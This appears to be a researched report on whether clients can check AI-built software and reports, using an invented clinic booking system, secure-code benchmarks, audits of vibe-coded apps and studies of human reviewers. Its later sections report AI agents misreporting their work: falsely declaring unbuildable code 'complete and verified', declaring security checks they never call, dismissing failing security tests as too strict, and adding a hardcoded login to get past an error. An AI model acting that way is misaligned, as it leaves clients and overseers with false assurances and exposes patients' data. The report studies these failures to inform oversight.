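# Human review of AI-generated work that clients cannot check: what is feasible and who should do it

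## When is a client unable to check AI-generated work?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. People now use agents to produce finished work such as applications, research papers and market analyses. The client is the person or organisation that commissions this work and relies on it. Many clients use an agent because they lack the skill to do the job themselves, which also leaves them unable to judge part of the result.

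Software is the most visible case. In "vibe coding", people describe an application in ordinary language, let an agent write it, and judge the result mainly by running it. Lovable, which sells this service, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026 (Deng, Fan and Meng, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, 2026). Many of these applications are probably harmless, and a private to-do list, for example, doesn't need expert review. An application becomes risky when other people's money, health or private data depend on qualities that the client cannot see.

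### The clinic's booking system

Suppose the owner of a small clinic, who cannot program, wants a website where patients book appointments, the receptionist manages the calendar and the clinicians keep visit notes. The owner describes this to an AI agent in a page of plain English, tries out drafts, asks for changes, and after three days has a working system on the public internet. It stores patients' names, contact details, reasons for visiting and visit notes. The agent also writes a report stating that all tests pass and the system is ready for use. The clinic has no programmer on staff and has not hired an outside one.

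Real cases resemble the invented clinic. Grant Blashki, a general practitioner in Melbourne with no coding background, used an agent to make ten applications, most of them in two or three days, and admits in *I'm a GP who's built 10 apps* (2025) to not fully understanding the code. Deng and colleagues audited live applications that agents had built and found a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large volume of customer information. The security firm Red Access found a hospital's application that leaked summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026).

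Several parties are involved in the clinic's system, and each knows a different part of it. The owner knows how the clinic runs and who should see what. The provider, the business that sells the agent's work or access to the agent, knows its platform's default settings and perhaps the faults that recur across its customers' applications, but it has probably never looked at the clinic's. The model developer, the company that trained the AI model the agent runs on, is sometimes also the provider. It knows how the model performs in tests but nothing about the clinic. The owner might also bring in a reviewer, a person who examines the work and can have it corrected or rejected. An outside programmer in that role can read the code but has to learn from the owner what the clinic needs. EU law calls anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in a professional capacity a deployer, and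 this may be the clinic itself.

So a system like this can go live without any one person having both read the code and understood what it is for.

### Search, experience and credence

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson drew the basic distinction in 1970 and later restated it with two examples in *Advertising as Information*. A shopper can inspect the style of a dress before paying, so style is a search quality. The taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality, because the shopper has to buy the tuna to find out. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists "the provision of software programs" among the prime examples, along with repair services, medical treatment and a taxi ride in an unknown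 city.

The booking system has qualities of each kind. The owner can see the calendar's layout in a draft before committing. Over some weeks of use, they will find out whether reminders arrive on time and whether two patients are ever booked into the same slot. But they will learn almost nothing from a year of smooth bookings about whether a stranger could read the visit notes. Security of this kind is a hidden property, meaning one that ordinary use does not reveal. A breach would show too late that the system was insecure, and the lack of a known breach is weak evidence that it is secure.

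Whether and when a buyer can check a quality depends on the buyer as well as the product. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a treatment is necessary, so there may be no credence problem. Likewise, a programmer who could read the clinic's code could check its access rules before anyone paid for it.

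Dulleck and colleagues distinguish two senses in which economists use "credence good". In the first, buyers do not know what they need but can tell afterwards whether what they bought helped. In the second, buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with organic food. The clinic's owner has both problems. They may not know that a system holding patient records should log who opened which record, and they could not tell whether such a log was complete if they asked for one.

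The owner is in one respect worse off than the customers in the usual economic models. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) describes customers who can typically tell after a repair whether it was sufficient, as a motorist can by seeing whether the car runs, but not whether all of it was necessary. With patient records, insufficient work goes unnoticed, because a system that leaves the records open to strangers books appointments just as well as a secure one.

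### Three questions a check can answer

Verification means gathering evidence that work has the properties it should have. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. NASA's systems engineering handbook uses "verification" for showing that a product conforms to its requirements or specifications, and "validation" for finding out whether it does what the customer intended in the setting where it will operate. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the same contrast as two questions, quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?"

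For a client who cannot read code, the question of whether the product is built right must be split again, into a part the client can answer by trying the system out and a part that trying it out reveals little about. That leaves three questions.

| Question | Example from the clinic | Can the owner answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system do what the owner asked? | A patient books a slot and the receptionist sees it | Largely, for the cases the owner tries |
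| Does it have the hidden properties it needs? | No patient can open another patient's notes | Hardly at all |
| Did the owner ask for the right thing? | Should the receptionist be able to read visit notes? | In part, and sometimes better than a programmer could |

Someone checking whether the system does what the owner asked must know what the owner asked for. A specification is a statement of what the work must do and must never do. The owner's page of plain English is a specification with little detail. An acceptance test is a check, agreed beforehand, that the work must pass before the client takes it over. The owner can write and run simple ones, such as booking an appointment, cancelling it and seeing whether the slot reopens, but each trial covers only the case the owner thought to try.

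That limit matters most for hidden properties. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) works through a rule that would suit the clinic: a user can read only the documents they own. It lists what must hold for a system to obey this rule. The system must return no document to anyone who has not logged in, reject expired logins, and never return a deleted document. No request by one user may return another user's document, whether through a direct link, a list, a search, a later page of results or an export. An owner who logs in as a test patient, sees only that patient's appointments and is satisfied has checked only one of several routes. If changing a number in the web address would open another patient's file, the owner will not discover it, because nobody would change that number in normal use.

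The question of whether the owner asked for the right thing has a different structure, which Sion and April set out in a notation that builds on earlier work by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Let *R* be what the people concerned actually need, *S* the written specification, *W* the assumptions about the world in which the system will run, and *P* the program. Sound development then satisfies two conditions, where ⊨ can be read as "guarantees":

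*P* ⊨ *S*, and *S* ∧ *W* ⊨ *R*.

In words, the program guarantees what the specification states, and the specification, together with true assumptions, guarantees what people need. Suppose the clinic's specification requires the program to text the phone number on each patient's file with a reminder that includes the reason for the visit. This assumes that each number belongs to one patient. If a teenager's file carries a parent's number, the program can follow the specification perfectly and still reveal to the parent something the teenager meant to keep private. Comparing *P* with *S* would not catch this, and Sion and April conclude that verification against the specification cannot close the gap between what people need and what someone wrote down.

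The owner has an advantage here. Blashki describes refining the order of questions and the way doctors move through forms, and argues that someone who has not worked as a general practitioner cannot anticipate such details. Sion and April's example also leaves a human to decide whether an administrator may read all documents. The equivalent question for the clinic is whether the receptionist may read visit notes, and a programmer could only guess at the answer. But the owner can settle such questions only if someone raises them, and will not think to ask for protections they have never heard of.

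People disagree about which of the questions a failure belongs to. Researchers told Axios that some vibe-coding tools made new applications public unless the user changed a setting. The chief executive of Replit, one of the platforms, answered that users choose whether an application is public or private and can switch with a single click. On that view the software did what the user asked, but for a patient whose notes were readable on the open web, it lacked privacy protection it plainly needed. Both descriptions can be accurate, and a client who never knew the setting existed is poorly placed to dispute either.

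Knowing that AI-written code can be faulty does not seem to help much. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, 54 each of non-developers, novice developers and professionals. The groups held broadly similar views of the code's strengths and weaknesses, but about 45% of the professionals reported always checking the code before use, while the only people who reported never checking it were non-developers. These habits are self-reported and the groups are fairly small, but the results fit earlier findings cited in the paper, in which users without training took the fact that a program runs as a sign that it is correct. Running the program shows, at least roughly, whether it does what they asked, but these users assume that its hidden properties are fine too.

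### What an agent changes

An owner who hired a freelance programmer ten years ago could not read the code either. The freelancer could have skipped the access rules (undertreatment), built something far more elaborate than a small clinic needs (overtreatment), or billed for work not done (overcharging). Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe these as problems that can arise when an expert knows more than the customer. In Chiu and Karni's restatement, Darby and Karni traced the problem to the customer's lack of expertise to assess the service and to the same seller both diagnosing the need and supplying the remedy, because combining the two is cheaper. An AI agent that decides what the clinic's request requires and then builds it fits this description. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, treats a language model as an expert seller whose expertise the consumer cannot adequately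 evaluate.

Societies have ways of managing this problem with human experts. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention the physician's oath and its counterpart in law, warranties, the separation of doctors from pharmacies, and the old advice to ask the mechanic for the replaced part. None of these requires the customer to learn the trade. It is less clear how well they would work for AI, because the economic models concern sellers who gain by cheating. Deng and colleagues trace the faults they found to defects in the agents' memory, objectives and knowledge, which involve no such motive. Incentives can still influence the provider, which decides how much checking to build into its product.

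The most obvious difference with an agent is how much it produces. The code may run to many thousands of lines, and three days is little time for an owner to think about what the system should never do. Sion and April say that line-by-line review cannot keep pace with agents' output, and want people to inspect the evidence about the code instead. Watching the agent work is no easier. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that people who face a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

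Presentation can also mislead a client. A hurried freelancer's work often looked hurried, with missing documents and awkward screens, which gave the client some warning. An agent supplies clean screens, orderly documentation and a confident report whether or not the access rules are sound. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a signal of accuracy. This contributes to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. A similar problem occurs outside software. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most of the unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A reader who only checked that such a number existed somewhere in the agent's files would nearly always find it and be wrongly reassured.

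A report that the tests passed calls for particular caution, because the agent wrote the tests as well as the code. If it misread the owner's request, the tests may contain the same misreading and pass anyway, so the owner sees the same result as if the code were right. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, a 2026 paper, also argues that such tests are no longer independent evidence, and adds that unit tests (small automated checks on single pieces of code) can be a poor fit for non-technical users in any case. The code itself may still be good. In Sion and April's study, the programs were correct, but the agent's tests missed faults that the researchers planted.

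The last change is that, with an agent, nobody has to understand the code before patients start using it. Programmers seldom need a licence, so the clinic never had the protection that a patient has with a doctor. But the freelancer had to understand the code well enough to make it work, and the owner could ask why the visit notes were stored in a certain way and get an answer from someone with a reputation to lose. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the means to carry it out. The clinic has no sign-off, which is a named person's recorded statement that they reviewed stated properties of the work and accept responsibility for that review. The agent's readiness report is not a sign-off, because no person made it. The owner's click on "publish" is not one either, at least for access to the visit notes, because the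 owner never reviewed that access and would not have known how.

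## What faults stay hidden in work that seems to function?

To measure how often agents write code that works but is insecure, researchers score the same code twice, first on whether it does what it should and then on whether it withstands an attack. The two scores differ widely, and audits of live applications find the same kinds of fault.

### Working code and secure code

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a test built from 186 features of open-source Python projects. A human programmer had once written each feature with a vulnerability that someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature's code and asked an agent to write it again. The request described only what the feature should do, although the agent's general instructions included a brief reminder to consider security. Of the 12 combinations of model and agent software, Claude 4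 Sonnet running in SWE-agent got the most features working. It produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so roughly four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable.

Such a solution often has no visible fault. In one task, the agent wrote the password-checking function for Django, a framework that many websites use. The function worked, but it ran measurably faster in some cases than in others, so an attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames exist.

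Those models date from 2025. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026 on 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. The researchers turned each vulnerability into three tasks of increasing size: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a large part of the project. This time the request never mentioned security. They then reran four of the models with one added sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

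| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not run |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not run |

The results vary a lot with the kind of fault. Agents did best on memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, where 34.3% of attempts both worked and were secure. A careful programmer writes that check as part of the loop, and so do many agents. On access control, 91.7% of attempts worked and 18.3% were also secure. For the access fault in the clinic example, where changing a number in the web address opens someone else's file, 98.4% worked and 19.8% were also secure. When the task was to keep private information out of what the software returned,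 only 0.7% of attempts succeeded.

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the agent can see. It can see from the code that a bounds check is needed, but the code doesn't specify who may read a record.

These rates do not mean that three quarters of AI-built applications are insecure, because both teams picked places where programmers had already made mistakes, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder cases among the public vulnerabilities they drew on. But the security tests for each task check for only one known weakness, so code that passes them may contain others. We can't tell from either benchmark whether agents do worse than programmers, since every task began with a human mistake.

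*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, reports that an automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded changes, 0.15 in changes that a person and an agent wrote together, and 0.12 in changes by people alone. The comparison is rough, because the scanner's findings are not confirmed vulnerabilities and people may well choose vibe coding for different kinds of project. Still, the rate for joint work is close to the rate for people alone, which suggests that the higher rate in vibe-coded changes comes less from using AI than from leaving the work to it.

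### How one missing rule exposes every record

In many AI-built applications, the web page sends requests directly to the database. *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), the security advisory for a flaw in applications built with Lovable, describes this arrangement. The page runs in the visitor's browser and sends its requests with a key that every visitor receives. Because the key is public by design, protecting the data depends on row-level security, a set of database rules for who may read or change which rows of each table.

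Suppose the clinic's system works this way and the agent forgot the rule for the table of visit notes.

1. A patient logs in and opens the page "My visits". The page asks the database for the notes that belong to patient 217.
2. The database looks for a rule that limits what this person may read, finds none, and returns whatever the request asked for.
3. The page shows patient 217's notes and nobody else's, exactly as it should.
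4. Another patient opens the browser's developer tools, which come with every major browser, and finds the request. They delete the part about the patient number and send it again. The database returns every note in the clinic.

A rule can also exist and be useless. Palmer warns against rules whose condition is simply "true", which let everyone they apply to read everything. A sound rule compares the ID of the logged-in user with the ID stored in each row. From the patient's own page, all three cases look alike:

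| Rule on the visit notes | What the patient's page shows | What an altered request returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | The patient's own notes | Every note, even to someone with no account |
| Any logged-in user may read | The patient's own notes | Every note, to anyone with an account |
| A user may read only rows with their own ID | The patient's own notes | The patient's own notes |

An owner who clicks through the system as a test patient sees only the middle column. Logging in as a second patient would not help, because the page would again request only that patient's notes.

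Staff accounts can have a subtler version of the problem, because row-level rules cover whole rows and cannot hide one field while showing another. If the agent stored each visit note in the same row as the appointment time, a rule that lets the receptionist read the appointment also lets them read the note, even if the calendar never displays it. The advisory recommends putting sensitive and ordinary data in separate tables. An owner cannot tell from the calendar which design the agent chose.

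### Faults in live applications

Matt Palmer found the Lovable flaw in March 2025 on a website that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal pages. Changing one request returned the whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a script that visited the home pages of 1,645 projects in a showcase of Lovable applications and tried the same change. It found inadequate access rules in 170 of them, about 10%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services. The script never logged in or went beyond the home page, so it probably missed some cases.

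In April 2025 Lovable added a security scan. According to Palmer, the scan checked only whether a table had a rule, so a rule that lets any logged-in user read everything would have passed. A month later Palmer went back to the first website. It now seemed to enforce its rules for logged-in users, but a request with the login details removed could still read the data and add a new record marked as paid.

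Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, which is a reason for some caution about the wider criticism of the company. Lovable's recorded objection, however, is about who was at fault for the exposure. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, notes that Lovable disputes the flaw because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data.

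Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in January 2026, had the same gap on a larger scale. Its founder had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, reports that the firm's researchers found the public database key within minutes of browsing the site as ordinary visitors. The database had no row-level rules, so anyone could read about 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations and 1.5 million access tokens, which could be used to take over any agent's account. Some conversations contained keys to users' OpenAI accounts.

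The repair took several attempts. Moltbook's team closed the most sensitive tables within an hour and a half of the report and more tables soon after. Wiz then found that strangers could still edit posts, and tested this by changing one. After the team fixed that, Wiz found more open tables, including one with more than 29,000 of the email addresses. Wiz sells security products and has an interest in alarming stories, but it published a timeline, and another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the misconfiguration independently.

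Audits of the complete code find far more than Palmer's script did. Deng and colleagues randomly selected 200 live web applications from a collection of open-source projects written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable. AI auditors produced 11,150 raw reports. The researchers removed duplicates and tried harmless attacks, then two of them confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities by hand and rated about two thirds as critical or high severity. Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one vulnerability, and 64% had a fault in access control. The sample excludes applications with private code, which may be better or worse.

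Owners trying out their application in the ordinary way would have missed several of the faults. In one application, a comment in the login code said that password verification would be added later and that the program should just log the user in for now, but the agent never added it. The owner would have typed the right password and got in as expected, but anyone who knew a user's email address could also have got in without the password. In another, the agent added an access check to a new part of the application but left 11 older routes without it. In a third, it got around a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password, and the error went away.

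Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes a method that starts with published vulnerabilities. For each one, the team finds the change that fixed it, traces the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them, and checks that earlier change for the signature of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag. The team then uses a language model to judge whether the earlier change caused the vulnerability.

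Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* (2026) reports 74 confirmed cases of vulnerabilities in AI-generated code, 14 of critical and 25 of high severity, among more than 43,000 advisories. The tracker's page, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, lists 78 up to 24 March 2026. The monthly figure rose from six in January to 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

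This is a tiny share of all advisories, but the method can only give a lower bound. Some tools leave no signature, and some developers remove it. The tracker also needs a public repair, and only 24% of the advisories it scanned had one. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, told Infosecurity Magazine that the true number in open-source software was probably 400 to 700. The rise over the months is hard to interpret because people were also publishing much more AI-written code. The tracker would not count faults in a private system like the clinic's.

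### Reports and freelance work

Written work can hide faults just as well. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by Deloitte Australia on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, read the report and noticed that it cited a book by a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, its subject was outside the professor's field, and it did not exist. The report also contained other invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

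That October, Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations still stood.

Anyone can look up a book title, so this fault was much easier to check than an access rule. Yet a large consultancy and a government department both missed it, and an outside reader who happened to know the professor's work caught it. Even if the department had checked every reference, it might still not have known whether the analysis was sound.

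For other kinds of work, the best evidence is the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether a client would accept what an agent delivers. It contains 240 real freelance projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects cover fields including architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief, and count it as a success if it is at least as good.

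When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In the results of July 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Fable 5 reached 15.8%, as reported in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Import AI (2026) gave 16.1% for Fable 5 that month, but the index's own page has the lower figure.)

Most of the other deliverables probably fell short in ways that a client could see, so the failure rate doesn't measure hidden faults. One example clearly shows a hidden fault. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have been pleased. They would have had to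 open the model in design software to discover the problem, and many people who commission such pictures can't use that software.

The July results also leave out newer models. On a different test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of 122 professional tasks and Opus 5.5 passed 43.4%. The two tests are too different for the higher figures to show progress since July. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that projects in the Remote Labor Index and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. The clinic's page of plain English is neither, so the index may slightly overstate how well agents would do that kind of job.

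### When the agent's own report is wrong

Clients who cannot inspect the work tend to rely on the agent's account of it. Wu and colleagues describe a run in which that account would have misled them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to rewrite a component that imports settings from an uploaded archive. Its one attempt to build the program failed because the test machine had no internet connection. The agent attributed the failure to the network rather than its code, reread its own file, and declared it "complete and verified against all spec requirements". The code called a nonexistent function, so the program could not be built at all. Other agents hit the same network failure on the same task and found a way to build the program offline.

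A client would have discovered that falsehood when they tried to start the program. Kimi-K3's attempt at the same task is more worrying for someone in the owner's position. The agent wrote its own tests, found and fixed a fault in how the component handled damaged archives, and finished with all 33 checks passing. The researchers' 14 functional tests also passed. But all four attacks succeeded, because a malicious archive could make the server carry out actions the attacker chose. The agent could truthfully say that every check had passed, but it had never checked what a malicious upload could do.

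The researchers also read 20 failed runs from each model to see what had gone wrong. When Kimi-K3's own tests showed odd security behavior, it sometimes argued that the test was too strict and left the code alone. GLM-5.3 delivered code that declared security checks but never called them. Anyone skimming the code would find those checks reassuring. Since the researchers read only failed runs, these examples don't show how often agents misreport their work.

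The Center for AI Safety saw a milder form of the problem in freelance projects, where agents tended to overrate their own output. It added a second agent to criticise each deliverable and send it back for revision, and reports that this improved the results.

### What has improved with newer models

Agents have become much better at writing code that works, and somewhat better at making it secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review that tested the strongest models of October 2026, found that better programming models also write safer code by default. On BaxBench, a benchmark for server-side web application code, the leading closed models scored 56% to 59% for secure, working code, compared with 26% to 33% for a group of weaker open models.

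On SusVibes, the leading models still passed the functional tests on 38 to 44 percentage points more tasks than the security tests, compared with about 45 points for Claude 4 Sonnet in 2025. The gap can stay similar while both scores improve, but a client who accepts whatever works is still taking on many vulnerable solutions. Zhao and colleagues had already seen function improve faster than security from one model to the next. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro got twice as many features working as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on tasks that both models could solve, the share of secure solutions rose only by a factor of 1.3. With the other two agent programs, the newer model did no better on that measure than the older one.

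Newer agents seem to respond better to requests for security. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of vulnerability each task involved. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and slightly fewer features worked. In the 2026 tests by Wu and colleagues, one general sentence asking for security raised the same measure by 15 to 22 points for three of the four models, with hardly any loss of function. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but a client can easily add such a sentence. Deng and colleagues also found that asking for a production-ready application, or using agent software with built-in security measures, reduced vulnerabilities but did not eliminate them.

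The reminder helped least with protecting private information, which is where the clinic needs it most. Even with the reminder, the models almost never withheld this information, because a general request for security does not specify what should stay private.

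## What can a client without expertise check?

A client who cannot read code can still check much of what a system does, and can check that it doesn't do some of the things it must never do. But many clients check little, and people who do look for errors miss a large share of them, often because they judge the agent's description of the work instead of the work.

### What people say about their checking

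Fawzy and colleagues sorted the 162 vibe coders in their study into three groups: non-developers without formal training; novices who had done tutorials, coursework or small projects; and professionals who wrote or reviewed code for a job or for research. All three groups found AI-generated code useful for prototypes but often flawed.

Professionals, novices and non-developers differed in how often they checked code before using it. About 45% of the professionals said they always did, a similar share of the novices chose "often", and the non-developers spread their answers over the lower frequencies. Only non-developers answered "never", but the paper's text gives no percentage for that answer, so it doesn't establish that such people are common. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again instead of finding a fault themselves, and more likely to give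 up because they couldn't understand the code.

The groups hardly differed on other questions. When the researchers asked participants whether they tested or reviewed code carefully before using it, the median answer in all three groups was "agree". This is hard to reconcile with the differences in frequency. Perhaps some people consider clicking through a few screens a careful test, while others would also expect to read the access rules.

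After the researchers controlled for how long and how much people had used vibe coding, and how many hours they programmed without it, people's group no longer predicted how often they checked. People who programmed more without vibe coding checked more often, and 46% of the non-developers never programmed without it. If checking is a habit that comes with practice, warning clients about the risks will probably not be enough to get them to check.

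All of this comes from an online survey in which people described their own behavior, and they may well overstate how careful they are. An earlier review by the same team, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), also relied on people's own accounts, drawn from 101 blogs, forum threads and similar sources. It found that people commonly skipped testing, trusted the AI's output uncritically and handed the checking back to the AI.

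### What people catch when they look

Experiments can show more, because the researchers know which results are wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf and shows its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants. Eight people in the second study had also taken part in the first, while everyone in the third was new. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and already knew something about agents, so none of them was much like the clinic's owner, who would probably find it harder to check the agent's work.

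In the first study, participants ran three everyday tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked.

| Task | Wrong results among completed attempts | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | The order included garlic puffs and fries |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | Usually, the agent did not scroll down to the relevant recipes |
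| Work out what a family saves with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent guessed the youth price |

These results remained wrong after a person had the chance to correct them. In six of the runs on the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants realised this. Neither error takes any technical skill to understand.

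For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a few sentences with links to screenshots. A "specification" summary listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants then judged finished answers.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
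|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are at least as informative as the scores. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that they would believe the result because the steps seemed logical. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

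The third study added the specification summary to Magentic-UI's usual display, with links from each requirement to the supporting text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the usual display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

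| Measure | Usual display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Share of all judgments that were right | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7, when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People who caught an error did so faster with the new display, by about two thirds of a standard deviation (−0.65), but the interval for this estimate includes zero, so there may be no true effect. Over all answers, the gain in speed was smaller (−0.29). The interval for the effect on confidence only just excludes zero.

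The accuracy figures amount to 35 right judgments out of 48 with the usual display and 37 with the new one. By calculation from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra right judgments came from correct answers that participants no longer doubted. The new display therefore did not help participants catch more errors overall, and those who missed errors became more confident.

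Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed. The marks were based on the agent's own record, so participants also saw one beside any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met. Anyone who relies on an agent's completed checklist has the same problem.

A larger experiment had similar results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one regular user admitted to looking closely at an agent's work only when something had gone wrong.

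Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people more like the clinic's owner. They asked 10 marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science to find flaws in AI analyses of sales data. Participants read plain-language explanations of what the code did. Every task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. Even so, every flaw got past at least one participant, and some that could have led to a bad business decision got past everyone.

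In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of the 10 people surveyed noticed this. In a second survey of 18 people, the researchers split the explanation into separate steps, and eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the problem. Only four of the other nine, who also saw two technical alternatives for each step, noticed it. On some other tasks the alternatives seemed to help, so their overall effect is unclear.

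Omissions were harder to see than mistakes. Most participants in the first survey missed that an analysis of peaks in sales had ignored the time of year, though they worked in marketing and presumably knew that it matters. These participants also had an advantage over a client, because Virk and Liu had checked that each explanation matched the code. The AI model was old, but newer models' errors are not necessarily easier for a layperson to find.

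### Routines in small businesses

Clients can check work better when they have something to compare it with. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people in 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. Most of them used AI for material that went to customers, and they had worked out their own ways of checking it.

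At a Kenyan law firm, a librarian checked with the official Gazette and the government printers whether Parliament had changed a law, and a partner told the team to go back to the statutes. A financial consultant gave the same prompt to three AI tools and compared the answers. When the links an AI tool gave as sources led to error pages, a sales manager looked for other sources that could support its claims. Some businesses kept certain decisions away from AI. A manager at a printing firm would let it analyse finances but never make a financial decision.

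The librarian's check is the strongest of these because the Gazette does not depend on the AI. Asking three tools is weaker because models trained on much of the same text may share an error, and when their answers differ, the client still has to choose between them. A lawyer who challenged one answer received a different version and wondered which to believe.

The interviews do not show how many errors these routines caught, and the tools have changed a great deal since 2023. But one trainer in the power sector described a limit that still applies, which is that outside your own field "you cannot review it, you cannot check". By that standard, the clinic's owner can check the appointment book but not the database rules.

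### Checks that need no code

In a Romanian project, a primary school teacher and a computer scientist used Google AI Studio to build a database of school trips. The teacher, who is not a developer, did about 80% of the testing and correction, according to *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026).

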